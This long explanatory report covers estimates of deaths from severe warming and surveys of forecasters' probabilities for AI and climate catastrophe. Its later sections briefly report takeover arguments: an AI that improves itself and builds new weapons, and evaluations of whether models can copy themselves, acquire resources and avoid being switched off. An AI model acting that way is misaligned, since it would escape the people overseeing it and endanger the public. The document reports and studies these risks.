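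The weak point is extending the result from one patch to the whole planet. The researchers represented the rest of the world's atmosphere and ocean with simple equations, including the slow descent of air that holds the cloud deck down, and small changes in these assumptions move the threshold. In a later paper they placed it several hundred ppm higher under different conditions. To confirm the result, other groups would have to find the same break-up in models that join fine-scale clouds to a realistic global circulation, which takes enormous computing power. In its favour, the result might explain why the world was so warm 50 million years ago, which ordinary models have struggled to reproduce.

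Carbon dioxide reached 426.8 ppm in 2025. At 3 ppm a year, somewhat faster than the average rise since 1992, it would take more than 250 years to reach 1,200 ppm. The old high-emission scenario came close to that level by 2100, which is one reason the retreat from it matters so much. The danger remains because the fuel is still in the ground, and burning all five trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration to roughly 2,000 ppm.

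## How many people could severe warming kill?

Estimates of how many people warming will kill vary far more than estimates of the warming itself. They range from about 250,000 deaths a year to a billion or more over a century, and the billion-death estimate assumes less warming than some of the lower ones. Most of the gap comes from indirect deaths. Researchers know fairly well how many more people die on hot days, but much less about what happens when several harvests fail at once, food prices jump and governments fall.

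### How heat turns into deaths

People shed heat mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. Scientists therefore gauge dangerous heat by the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporating water can produce at a given air temperature and humidity. Human skin stays at about 35°C. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade within hours, because the body could no longer lose heat. They estimated that such conditions would begin to appear in some regions at about 7°C of global warming, and that 11 to 12°C of warming would spread them to the places where most people now live. The real limit is probably lower. In experiments at Penn State, the core temperatures of young, healthy volunteers in a hot, humid chamber began to climb at wet-bulb temperatures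 of around 31°C.

Most people who die from heat do so in conditions well below either limit. The European heatwave of 2003 killed about 70,000 people, mostly elderly, though the wet-bulb temperature never came close to 35°C. Researchers have better data on heat than on any other way that warming kills, because they can compare daily deaths with daily temperatures in hundreds of cities. But records are thin in many of the hottest and poorest countries, and projections for 2100 involve temperatures that those places have never had. Warming also prevents some deaths from cold, which partly offsets the deaths from heat.

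Crop models are reasonably good at estimating how warming affects the average yield of one crop in one region. They are worse at predicting failures in several regions at once, and they can't show who will go hungry, because that depends on trade and incomes. *Over a billion people's food supplies threatened by the accelerating climate crisis* (Aris, 2024) describes a simulation by Tom Kompas and colleagues in which heat and water shortages cut food production by 20% in some countries and leave another billion people food insecure by 2050. *Far more countries face critical food insecurity if world heats up* (e-mc2.gr) describes an analysis that projects 2°C of warming would raise food insecurity by 22% on average in low-income countries and 3% in high-income ones. Neither study shows how many of these people would die.

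Scientists can project where mosquitoes will thrive or how high a storm surge will reach, but the number of deaths from disease and flooding depends heavily on how people respond. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Amphan hit the same coast in 2020 and killed fewer than 200 across the whole region, largely because forecasters predicted it and millions of people evacuated. Deaths from displacement and conflict are the hardest to model because they depend on politics as well as weather.

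### The estimates built from health data

In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) projected that, on a medium-high emissions path, climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. For 2030, it attributed 95,000 deaths to undernutrition in children, 60,000 to malaria, 48,000 to diarrhoea and 38,000 to heat among elderly people. WHO left out river flooding, water scarcity, economic damage and conflict because it had no good way to quantify them, so it did not present the estimate as a full toll.

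Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, looked further ahead and at higher temperatures. He surveyed 100 studies and chose three, including WHO's, that came closest to projecting deaths worldwide after people had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioning. From these he estimated a curve:

δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T²

Here T is the warming above pre-industrial levels, δ is the proportional increase in the death rate, and β₁ and β₂ are constants fitted to the studies. Bressler added the curve to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, so that emissions raised temperatures, which raised the death rate.

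The squared term makes each further degree deadlier than the last. Below 2°C, the curve gives roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year, but at 4°C it gives more than four million. A path to 4.1°C by 2100 leads to 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100. A path to 2.4°C leads to 9 million, so cutting the warming by about two-fifths prevents nearly nine-tenths of the deaths. Current policies lead to warming between these two levels, nearer 2.4°C. Bressler didn't mean the 2.4°C path as a definitive policy recommendation, according to State of the Planet (2021), Columbia University's climate news site.

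These totals cover only deaths caused directly by temperature. Bressler left out infectious disease, war, food supply and flooding because he found too few suitable projections. Even the estimates of temperature deaths are very uncertain. In his high case, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide kills three times as many people as in his central case, and in his low case it saves lives on balance.

### One death per thousand tonnes

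Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, assume that only 2°C of warming will cause about a billion early deaths over very roughly a century. They combine this with the estimate that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by 2°C. Dividing a trillion by a billion gives their "1,000-ton rule", according to which burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon kills one person in the future.

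The rule is therefore not evidence for the billion deaths, which are one of its inputs. That figure rests mainly on a lower and an upper bound. Pearce and Parncutt consider 100 million deaths an extreme best case, because it would mean a million deaths a year for a century with no increase. Their upper bound is 10 billion, roughly the whole population expected in 2100. A billion is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and they consider anything from 300 million to 3 billion likely. Even the lower bound is uncertain, because it depends on how many people warming kills now. In the published version of their article, *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, they put this at probably about a million a year, four times WHO's projection for the 2030s, but admit that the figure is hard to estimate.

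They also point out that Bressler found a similar rate, one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A thousand tonnes of carbon makes about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the two rates look close. But Bressler calculated the effect of one more tonne in a world already heading for 4.1°C, where his curve is steep. In a world heading for 2.4°C, he found one death for every 9,318 tonnes, and most tonnes do less harm than that because the warming they cause falls on the flat part of the curve. This is why his total is only 9 million deaths despite the similar rate per tonne.

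Their other check uses the "temperature niche", the range of average temperatures in which most people have historically lived. Other researchers estimated that 2°C of warming would leave about two billion people outside it if nobody moved. Pearce and Parncutt get a billion deaths by guessing that half of those people would die as a result. Living outside the niche is a hardship, but people with enough money and energy can survive it, and Pearce and Parncutt acknowledge that many Canadians already live there.

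Pearce has since written in The Conversation that a "scientific consensus" has formed around the rule. That claim goes far beyond the evidence. The review covers more than 180 articles, but the rule's figure still depends on the two bounds and a few loose comparisons. The article's description of the rule as an order-of-magnitude estimate is fairer, though even that may be too generous.

### The actuaries' billions

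Some of the largest death tolls cited for severe warming come from *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), published by Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries with the University of Exeter. Actuaries estimate risks for insurers and pension funds. The report's appendix includes a severity scale that defines a "catastrophic" loss of life as more than 2 billion deaths and an "extreme" one as more than 4 billion. Press coverage presented these numbers as a warning of what 2 or 3°C of warming by 2050 could do.

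The numbers define categories and aren't forecasts. Trust and colleagues rated the climate, nature, society and the economy separately, and said that catastrophic warming would not necessarily cause catastrophic mortality immediately. They did not rate mortality because there was "very limited research" on the potential for deaths on that scale. The other ratings are their own judgements, based on existing science.

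The climate row's threshold for "catastrophic" is also easy to reach, at more than 2°C of warming by 2050. At the recent rate of 0.26°C a decade, warming would reach about 2°C by then. According to a follow-up report covered in Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan*, 2°C before 2050 is likely without further action. The actuaries put two billion deaths on a separate row, so "catastrophic" warming does not by itself mean two billion deaths.

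Trust and colleagues have a good reason to consider such numbers. A European insurer has to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, so its actuaries start with what could ruin the company and work backwards. Trust and colleagues object that many climate assessments leave out whatever is hard to model, which in practice counts it as zero. They compare this to assessing the danger of an iceberg to the *Titanic* without considering that the ship might sink. The comparison supports planning for very bad outcomes, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

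### Why the totals differ so much

| Source | Warming | Deaths counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | Medium-high emissions path | Mainly undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat | About 250,000 a year, 2030–2050 |
| Bressler | 2.4°C by 2100 | Temperature only | 9 million, 2020–2100 |
| Bressler | 4.1°C by 2100 | Temperature only | 83 million, 2020–2100 |
| Pearce and Parncutt | 2°C | All causes | About 1 billion over roughly a century |
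| Trust and colleagues | More than 2°C by 2050 | All causes | No estimate, but a scale that runs to over 4 billion |

If Bressler's 9 million and Pearce and Parncutt's billion were both right, other causes would have to kill more than 100 people for every one killed by temperature. In WHO's figures for 2030, other causes kill about five people for every one killed by heat. Applying that ratio to Bressler's totals gives about 57 million deaths on the 2.4°C path and 530 million on the 4.1°C path. This rough estimate may be too high for the causes WHO covered, since WHO expected heat to account for a growing share of deaths. But it leaves out large famines and wars, and there would have to be a great many of them for 2°C of warming to kill a billion people.

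A billion deaths spread evenly over a century would not meet the forecasting definition of a global catastrophe. To meet it, warming would have to cause a sudden collapse in food supplies or a very large war.

### From failed harvests to collapse

In *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2024) looked for evidence of how such a collapse might happen. They define societal collapse as a lasting loss of population, identity or institutional complexity. No modern society has collapsed in quite the way ancient ones did, so they searched for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict and emigration, which usually accompany collapse. They screened about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 onwards. Twenty dealt with conflict, 12 with emigration and nine with starvation.

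They then drew a causal loop diagram for each study, with arrows connecting each cause to its effects. They merged these diagrams, which had about 950 variables and 1,150 links in total, into one with 39 variables and 105 links.

One path through the final diagram starts with a drought that destroys crops or dries up the water for irrigation. The country grows less food and has to import more. If other exporters have also had bad harvests, world prices rise and poorer households can't afford enough to eat. Some people starve, some leave, and some fight or turn against the government. Fighting then disrupts farming and trade, which makes the shortage worse, while emigrants put pressure on food and services in the countries that receive them. A harvest failure can therefore harm people in places where the rain fell normally. The diagram has about 32,000 such feedback loops.

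That number shows how complicated the problem is, but not how dangerous. A thick arrow in the diagram means that many studies examined a link, not that the effect is strong. Some arrows also depend on interpretation. Where a study linked world food prices directly to conflict, Richards and colleagues added national prices, affordability and hunger as intermediate steps, a plausible sequence that the study may not have tested. When studies disagreed, Richards and colleagues used the majority finding.

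The diagram also can't show how much hunger it takes to start a war. Researchers know roughly how little food a person can survive on, but Richards and colleagues found no comparable threshold for conflict or emigration. They also found no empirical study linking any of the three outcomes to the collapse of a modern society. There is some evidence for the individual steps, but nobody can yet combine them to estimate a death toll.

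A large enough shock could make the whole path more plausible. Trust and colleagues cite modelling in which a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, combined with 2.5°C of warming, eliminates more than half the world's land suitable for wheat and more than half the land suitable for maize. Trade can make up for one country's bad harvest, but it would help much less if most exporters were short of grain at the same time.

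### Are the worst cases neglected?

Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten co-authors argued in "Climate Endgame" (2022) that scientists have paid too little attention to outcomes like these. According to the University of Exeter's announcement of the paper, they want research on everything from the loss of 10% of humanity to extinction, and a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change. Co-author Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher, called for work across disciplines on how warming could cause mass death.

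They give four reasons to take collapse seriously:

- climate change contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to mass extinctions;
- it could directly trigger another disaster, such as a war or an epidemic;
- it could strain food, water and finance together until they all fail at once;
- it could leave humanity too weak to recover from a separate blow, such as a nuclear war.

The historical argument is the weakest of these. Drought probably helped bring down the Classic Maya and the Akkadian Empire, but Richards and colleagues note that most such societies were relatively isolated. A modern country can import grain after a bad harvest, though it also depends on suppliers who may stop exporting. The argument about several systems failing together is more worrying, but it is also the hardest to test. A country could cope with each problem alone and still be overwhelmed by all of them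 at once.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research had, if anything, focused too much on extremes. Thousands of studies had used the old high-emission scenario, which the three considered implausible. They wanted researchers to neither understate nor overstate the risk. Kemp's group answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

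Both sides have a point, because they are counting different things. A study can assume extreme emissions and estimate the change in maize yields without asking whether anybody starves, so there can be plenty of high-emission studies and hardly any on mass death. Trust and colleagues and Richards and colleagues both ran into a shortage of evidence, which supports Kemp's view that mass death is understudied. Burgess and colleagues are right about the emissions scenarios, and the fall in projected warming since 2014 has strengthened their case. Kemp replies by pointing to the "fat tail" of extreme outcomes. In the University of Exeter's announcement, he called ignoring worst cases "naive risk-management at best, and fatally foolish at worst." He also thinks warming could become catastrophic at modest levels, in which case less extreme emissions would be only partly reassuring.

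### Could farming survive 15°C?

John Halstead, a researcher who has written a book-length review of climate risk, thinks human extinction from warming is very unlikely. He argues that emissions are on track to be much lower than in the old worst-case scenario, that mammals did well in far hotter climates, and that better farming has so far raised yields faster than warming has lowered them. Large parts of the world would also stay habitable even if heat made outdoor work in the tropics deadly. He considers indirect harm, especially through conflict, the more serious danger. His case is weaker here because the evidence on indirect harm is the poorest, though even a terrible war over food would probably leave survivors.

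Halstead also advised the philosopher William MacAskill on the climate material in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill considered 15°C of warming, well above the simulated result of burning nearly all fossil fuels. His best guess was that farming would still be possible, because "the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions."

In *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2022) attacked MacAskill's claim about crops as part of a wider case against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The clearest objection to the claim comes from a reader, who points out in a comment below the article that MacAskill used the wrong threshold. Maize and rice plants may survive up to about 45°C, but they lose nearly all their grain if temperatures reach roughly 30 to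 34°C during flowering. The reader says this was the main point of MacAskill's own source.

The objection seems right, though incomplete. Iowa, in the middle of the American maize belt, has average July highs of about 30°C, and adding 15°C would bring them close to maize's lethal limit and past its limit for flowering. Farmers could plant in what is now late winter or move their crops toward the poles, but they would have less sunlight and often poorer soil. Sherwood and Huber estimate that most places where people now live would also have spells of heat that could kill anyone working in the fields.

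Other commenters defend the longtermists, though nothing they say supports the claim about crops. One argues that Torres misrepresents longtermists as having a rosy view of climate change, and quotes Halstead calling it one of the world's most important problems, though less neglected than AI or engineered viruses. Another, who worked on the book, says that MacAskill's team asked 106 experts for feedback, and rejects Torres's claim that five of the people thanked in the book were never consulted.

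MacAskill's claim that 15°C of warming wouldn't cause extinction doesn't depend on that sentence. A few million people farming near the poles would be enough for humanity to survive, but the world's farms now have to feed more than eight billion. If they could feed only half that number, billions might starve without humanity being close to extinction.

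## How likely do forecasters think each catastrophe is?

Forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Estimates of the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe are much scarcer, and most are 1 in 1,000 or lower. Forecasters can't calculate either probability from past cases, because there are none. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom), the AI industry's shorthand, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

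### The published estimates

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. When he revisited the book in 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest-emission paths looked less likely, but he didn't publish a new set of odds.

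Earlier attempts were cruder. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They also asked about wars, pandemics and nanotechnology, but not climate change. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong covered both threats in *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), giving 0.01% for extreme climate change and 0 to 10% for AI, a range that mostly reflects how little they thought anyone knew. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the US Congress required, discusses both threats but gives no overall probability of a catastrophe from AI.

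Metaculus asks its forecasters whether more than a tenth of humanity will die within a five-year period before 2100, and separately what the cause would be. Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, cites Metaculus figures of 3.99% for an AI failure that cuts the population by more than 10% and 1.9% for one that cuts it by more than 95%. Metaculus treats climate change and geoengineering as a single cause, so it has no figure for climate change alone.

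*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the faster scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including AI.

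The most detailed estimate for climate change is John Halstead's. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, his best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gave a higher figure. A comment on *Climate change problem profile* quotes its guess that climate change contributes something like 1 in 1,000 to other existential risks, such as war.

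The table gives the median answer for forecasts made by a group. It includes a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together.

| Source and date | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | AI | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Conference attendees | Human extinction | 2100 | 5% | not asked |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The two authors | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | one to two centuries | 0–10% | 0.01% |
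| Ord, 2020 | The author | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | not asked |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | not asked |
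| Tournament, 2022 | 29 AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | not asked |
| Metaculus, early 2020s | Public forecasters | Population falls by over 10% | 2100 | 3.99% | no separate figure |
| Follow-up, 2023 | 22 concerned and sceptical participants | Extinction, or collapse without recovery | 2100 | 20% and 0.12% | not asked |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | none | 5% | not asked |
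| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | no separate figure |
| Halstead, 2022 | The author | Existential catastrophe, indirectly caused | none given | – | 0.001% |
| 80,000 Hours, about 2022 | Its researchers | Contribution to other existential risks | none given | – | about 0.1% |

Headlines often use "catastrophe" for outcomes much milder than the worst ones considered here. A study of 272 AI experts, summarised in the forum post *New paper*, defined it as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina met through its losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of doing that much harm within five years.

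The 2026 panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, higher than the median expert's 62%. Superforecasters as a group therefore think serious harm from AI is likely, but they disagree with the experts about whether it could grow into a global catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

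The most thorough attempt to measure that disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with the institute's research director, describes how it began. Ord's book had come out just as COVID-19 was spreading, and afterwards some people claimed to have seen a pandemic coming. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had identified the superforecasters, looked for a systematic survey of such risks and couldn't find one.

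The organisers recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, mostly on particular risks. They spent about six months writing definitions, some of them pages long, because in earlier estimates "AI risk" had meant anything from annoyance to extinction.

Each participant began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts on the same teams. Finally, each team read other teams' conclusions and could revise its forecasts one last time. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total, and could win money for explanations their teammates found useful.

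In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups agreed almost exactly on natural dangers such as asteroids, putting the chance of extinction at roughly 0.004%. Geological and astronomical records give everyone a similar starting point for estimating these risks. For nuclear war, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.074% and the specialists at 0.55%. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

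Superforecasters and experts disagree about AI mostly over whether it will cause a global catastrophe at all. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The experts' extinction figure is 25% of their catastrophe figure (3% out of 12%), and the superforecasters' is about 18% (0.38% out of 2.13%). If those medians are a fair guide, the groups roughly agree on how often such a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone.

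Hadshar reports that sceptical forecasters, in their written arguments, stressed how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. They argued that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down isolated groups in the Sahara or Papua New Guinea. Worried forecasters answered that an AI could improve itself until it had weapons nobody had thought of, or could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project. They also argued that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

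The groups differed less about how capable AI would become. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2 or 3%. The superforecasters seem to have imagined a world that absorbs powerful AI gradually, with regulation keeping up.

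A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The two groups would therefore still be far apart even if they agreed about whether the technology will arrive. The gap was narrower for extinction by 2200, which the superforecasters put at 3% and the experts at 7% on the same assumption.

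### Why the tournament left out climate

The organisers listed climate change among their topics when they recruited participants, but they never asked for the probability of a climate catastrophe. They judged that the harm would occur too slowly to fit the five-year window in their definition of a catastrophe. Climate experts they interviewed also thought warming was very unlikely to cause human extinction.

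Warming would have to kill about 160 million people a year for five years to meet that definition. Bressler's curve gives a little over four million temperature-related deaths a year at 4°C. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would meet the definition. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over a few decades.

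Subtracting the superforecasters' estimates for named causes from their estimate for all causes doesn't give a reliable climate estimate. Their figures for catastrophe from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to about 8%, and their figure for all causes was 9.05%, which leaves about one percentage point for everything else. For extinction, the named causes add up to a little under 0.5%, out of a total of 1%. The remainder could include climate change, a danger nobody has thought of, or only statistical noise. These figures are medians, which don't have to add up, because the person in the middle of one ranking may not be in the middle of another. The superforecasters also gave their disease estimates in a separate survey.

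Climate figures are scarce partly for reasons of principle. *Existential Change*, a chapter in an academic book, argues that researchers should ask how much climate change raises overall risk, because it will almost certainly act together with other dangers. A forecaster who accepts this argument can still give a number, but it has to compare the risk in a future with more warming to the risk in one with less. None of the large surveys has asked for that comparison.

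### Four months of argument

Karger had hoped that discussion would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. Experts' estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because the forecasts weren't independent and news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

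Some exchanges didn't get far enough to change anyone's mind. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. But participants weren't simply stubborn, because in other discussions someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person changed their view at once.

The format didn't help. In comments under the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. This participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on an initial pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another had wanted calls instead of written comments. Around half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Smaller teams whose members talked to each other might have done better,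 and the institute soon tried a version of that.

### What would change their minds?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* divides them into "concerned" and sceptical groups. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

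The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. An AI that took control permanently and kept most people alive would not count, although Carlsmith would call that an existential catastrophe. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics 1%. The two estimates were still far apart, but they differed by a factor of 32 instead of 170.

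The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- the participants hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments;
- they expected different things to happen in the next few years;
- they agreed about the near future but not about the decades after it;
- they had different views of the world in general, for instance of how well societies cope with shocks.

Karger rejects poor engagement as an explanation. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and mostly understood each other by the end, but their estimates had barely moved. He was more disappointed that differing expectations about the near future didn't explain the gap, because events could have settled that disagreement soon. Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. The best one they found would, on average, close only about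 one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

A crux can be dramatic and still have little effect on average. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said a "yes" would raise their estimate to about 1%, roughly eight times its starting level. But they gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance. Today's estimate should equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

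0.12% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × x)

Solving this gives x = 0.11%. The sceptics therefore expected their estimate to fall only very slightly. They have also already said how much they should change it if the answer is "yes". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, because an agent that can break into a company can't necessarily keep itself running once its developer tries to stop it.

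The concerned group would also have revised its forecast based on the answer to that question, and on whether two major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year. Karger suggests that the group expected such a war to cause a surge of investment in AI, much as the Second World War led to the atomic bomb.

The institute has also tested a more systematic way to find such questions, called conditional trees. Researchers ask an expert which event in the next few years would most change the expert's mind, then ask what would matter next if that event had happened, and so on along each branch. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions this way. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each possible answer would affect their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. For questions with an answer by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as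 informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That figure is rough because only eight people judged the questions, but it suggests that forecasting sites mostly ask questions that are interesting in themselves but of little use for estimating the larger risk.

The explanations about the long run and about general outlook had more support. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their forecasts were also surprisingly close for a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included AI halving the population and greatly reducing well-being, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

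Karger takes this to mean that the groups disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous, which is partly right. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. They must therefore expect most of the danger to come later, to fall short of ending humanity, or both, so their low figure doesn't mean they consider AI safe. Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) later described the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

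### How to ask for a very small number

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and few short-run events are good proxies for the long-run outcome.

The usual way to reward accuracy also stops working. A common rule gives a forecaster a penalty of (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability is p expects to pay:

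p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

The expected penalty is lowest when f = p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But if humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% receives a penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% receives about 0.00001. This small difference gives forecasters little reason to do even an afternoon's research, and if humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to pay the prizes.

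For questions with deadlines after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting the others accurately. The method is based on the assumption that people who look hard for the truth tend to reach similar answers, so a careful thinker can predict other careful thinkers' answers.

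The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Better forecasters may be less worried about AI, but the expert figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters also did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community that has discussed forecasting together for years. That familiarity may have helped them predict each other's answers without making them better at predicting the future.

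The wording of a question can matter far more than any of this. When the institute asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks, their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then showed them the real probabilities of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

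Perhaps most people can't tell 2% from one in a million until they see some examples. If so, the lower figure is closer to what they believe. Karger gives an example from his interview with Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was around 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the real figure of about 1 in 50,000. But the examples may instead have given people a new number to copy. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose whatever was now the lowest number, perhaps meaning only "very unlikely".

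Nobody has repeated the test on the experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, since most of the experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 600. The participants may also have been anchored by their reading material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%.

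Experts make some of the same mistakes as other people. Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control the AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to believe, as with Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

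### How much weight can the numbers bear?

A probability of this kind expresses how strongly someone believes something. Although it is not a measurement, it can be useful because it shows other people what that person means by "a serious risk". Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Many people who consider themselves alarmed would give a lower figure.

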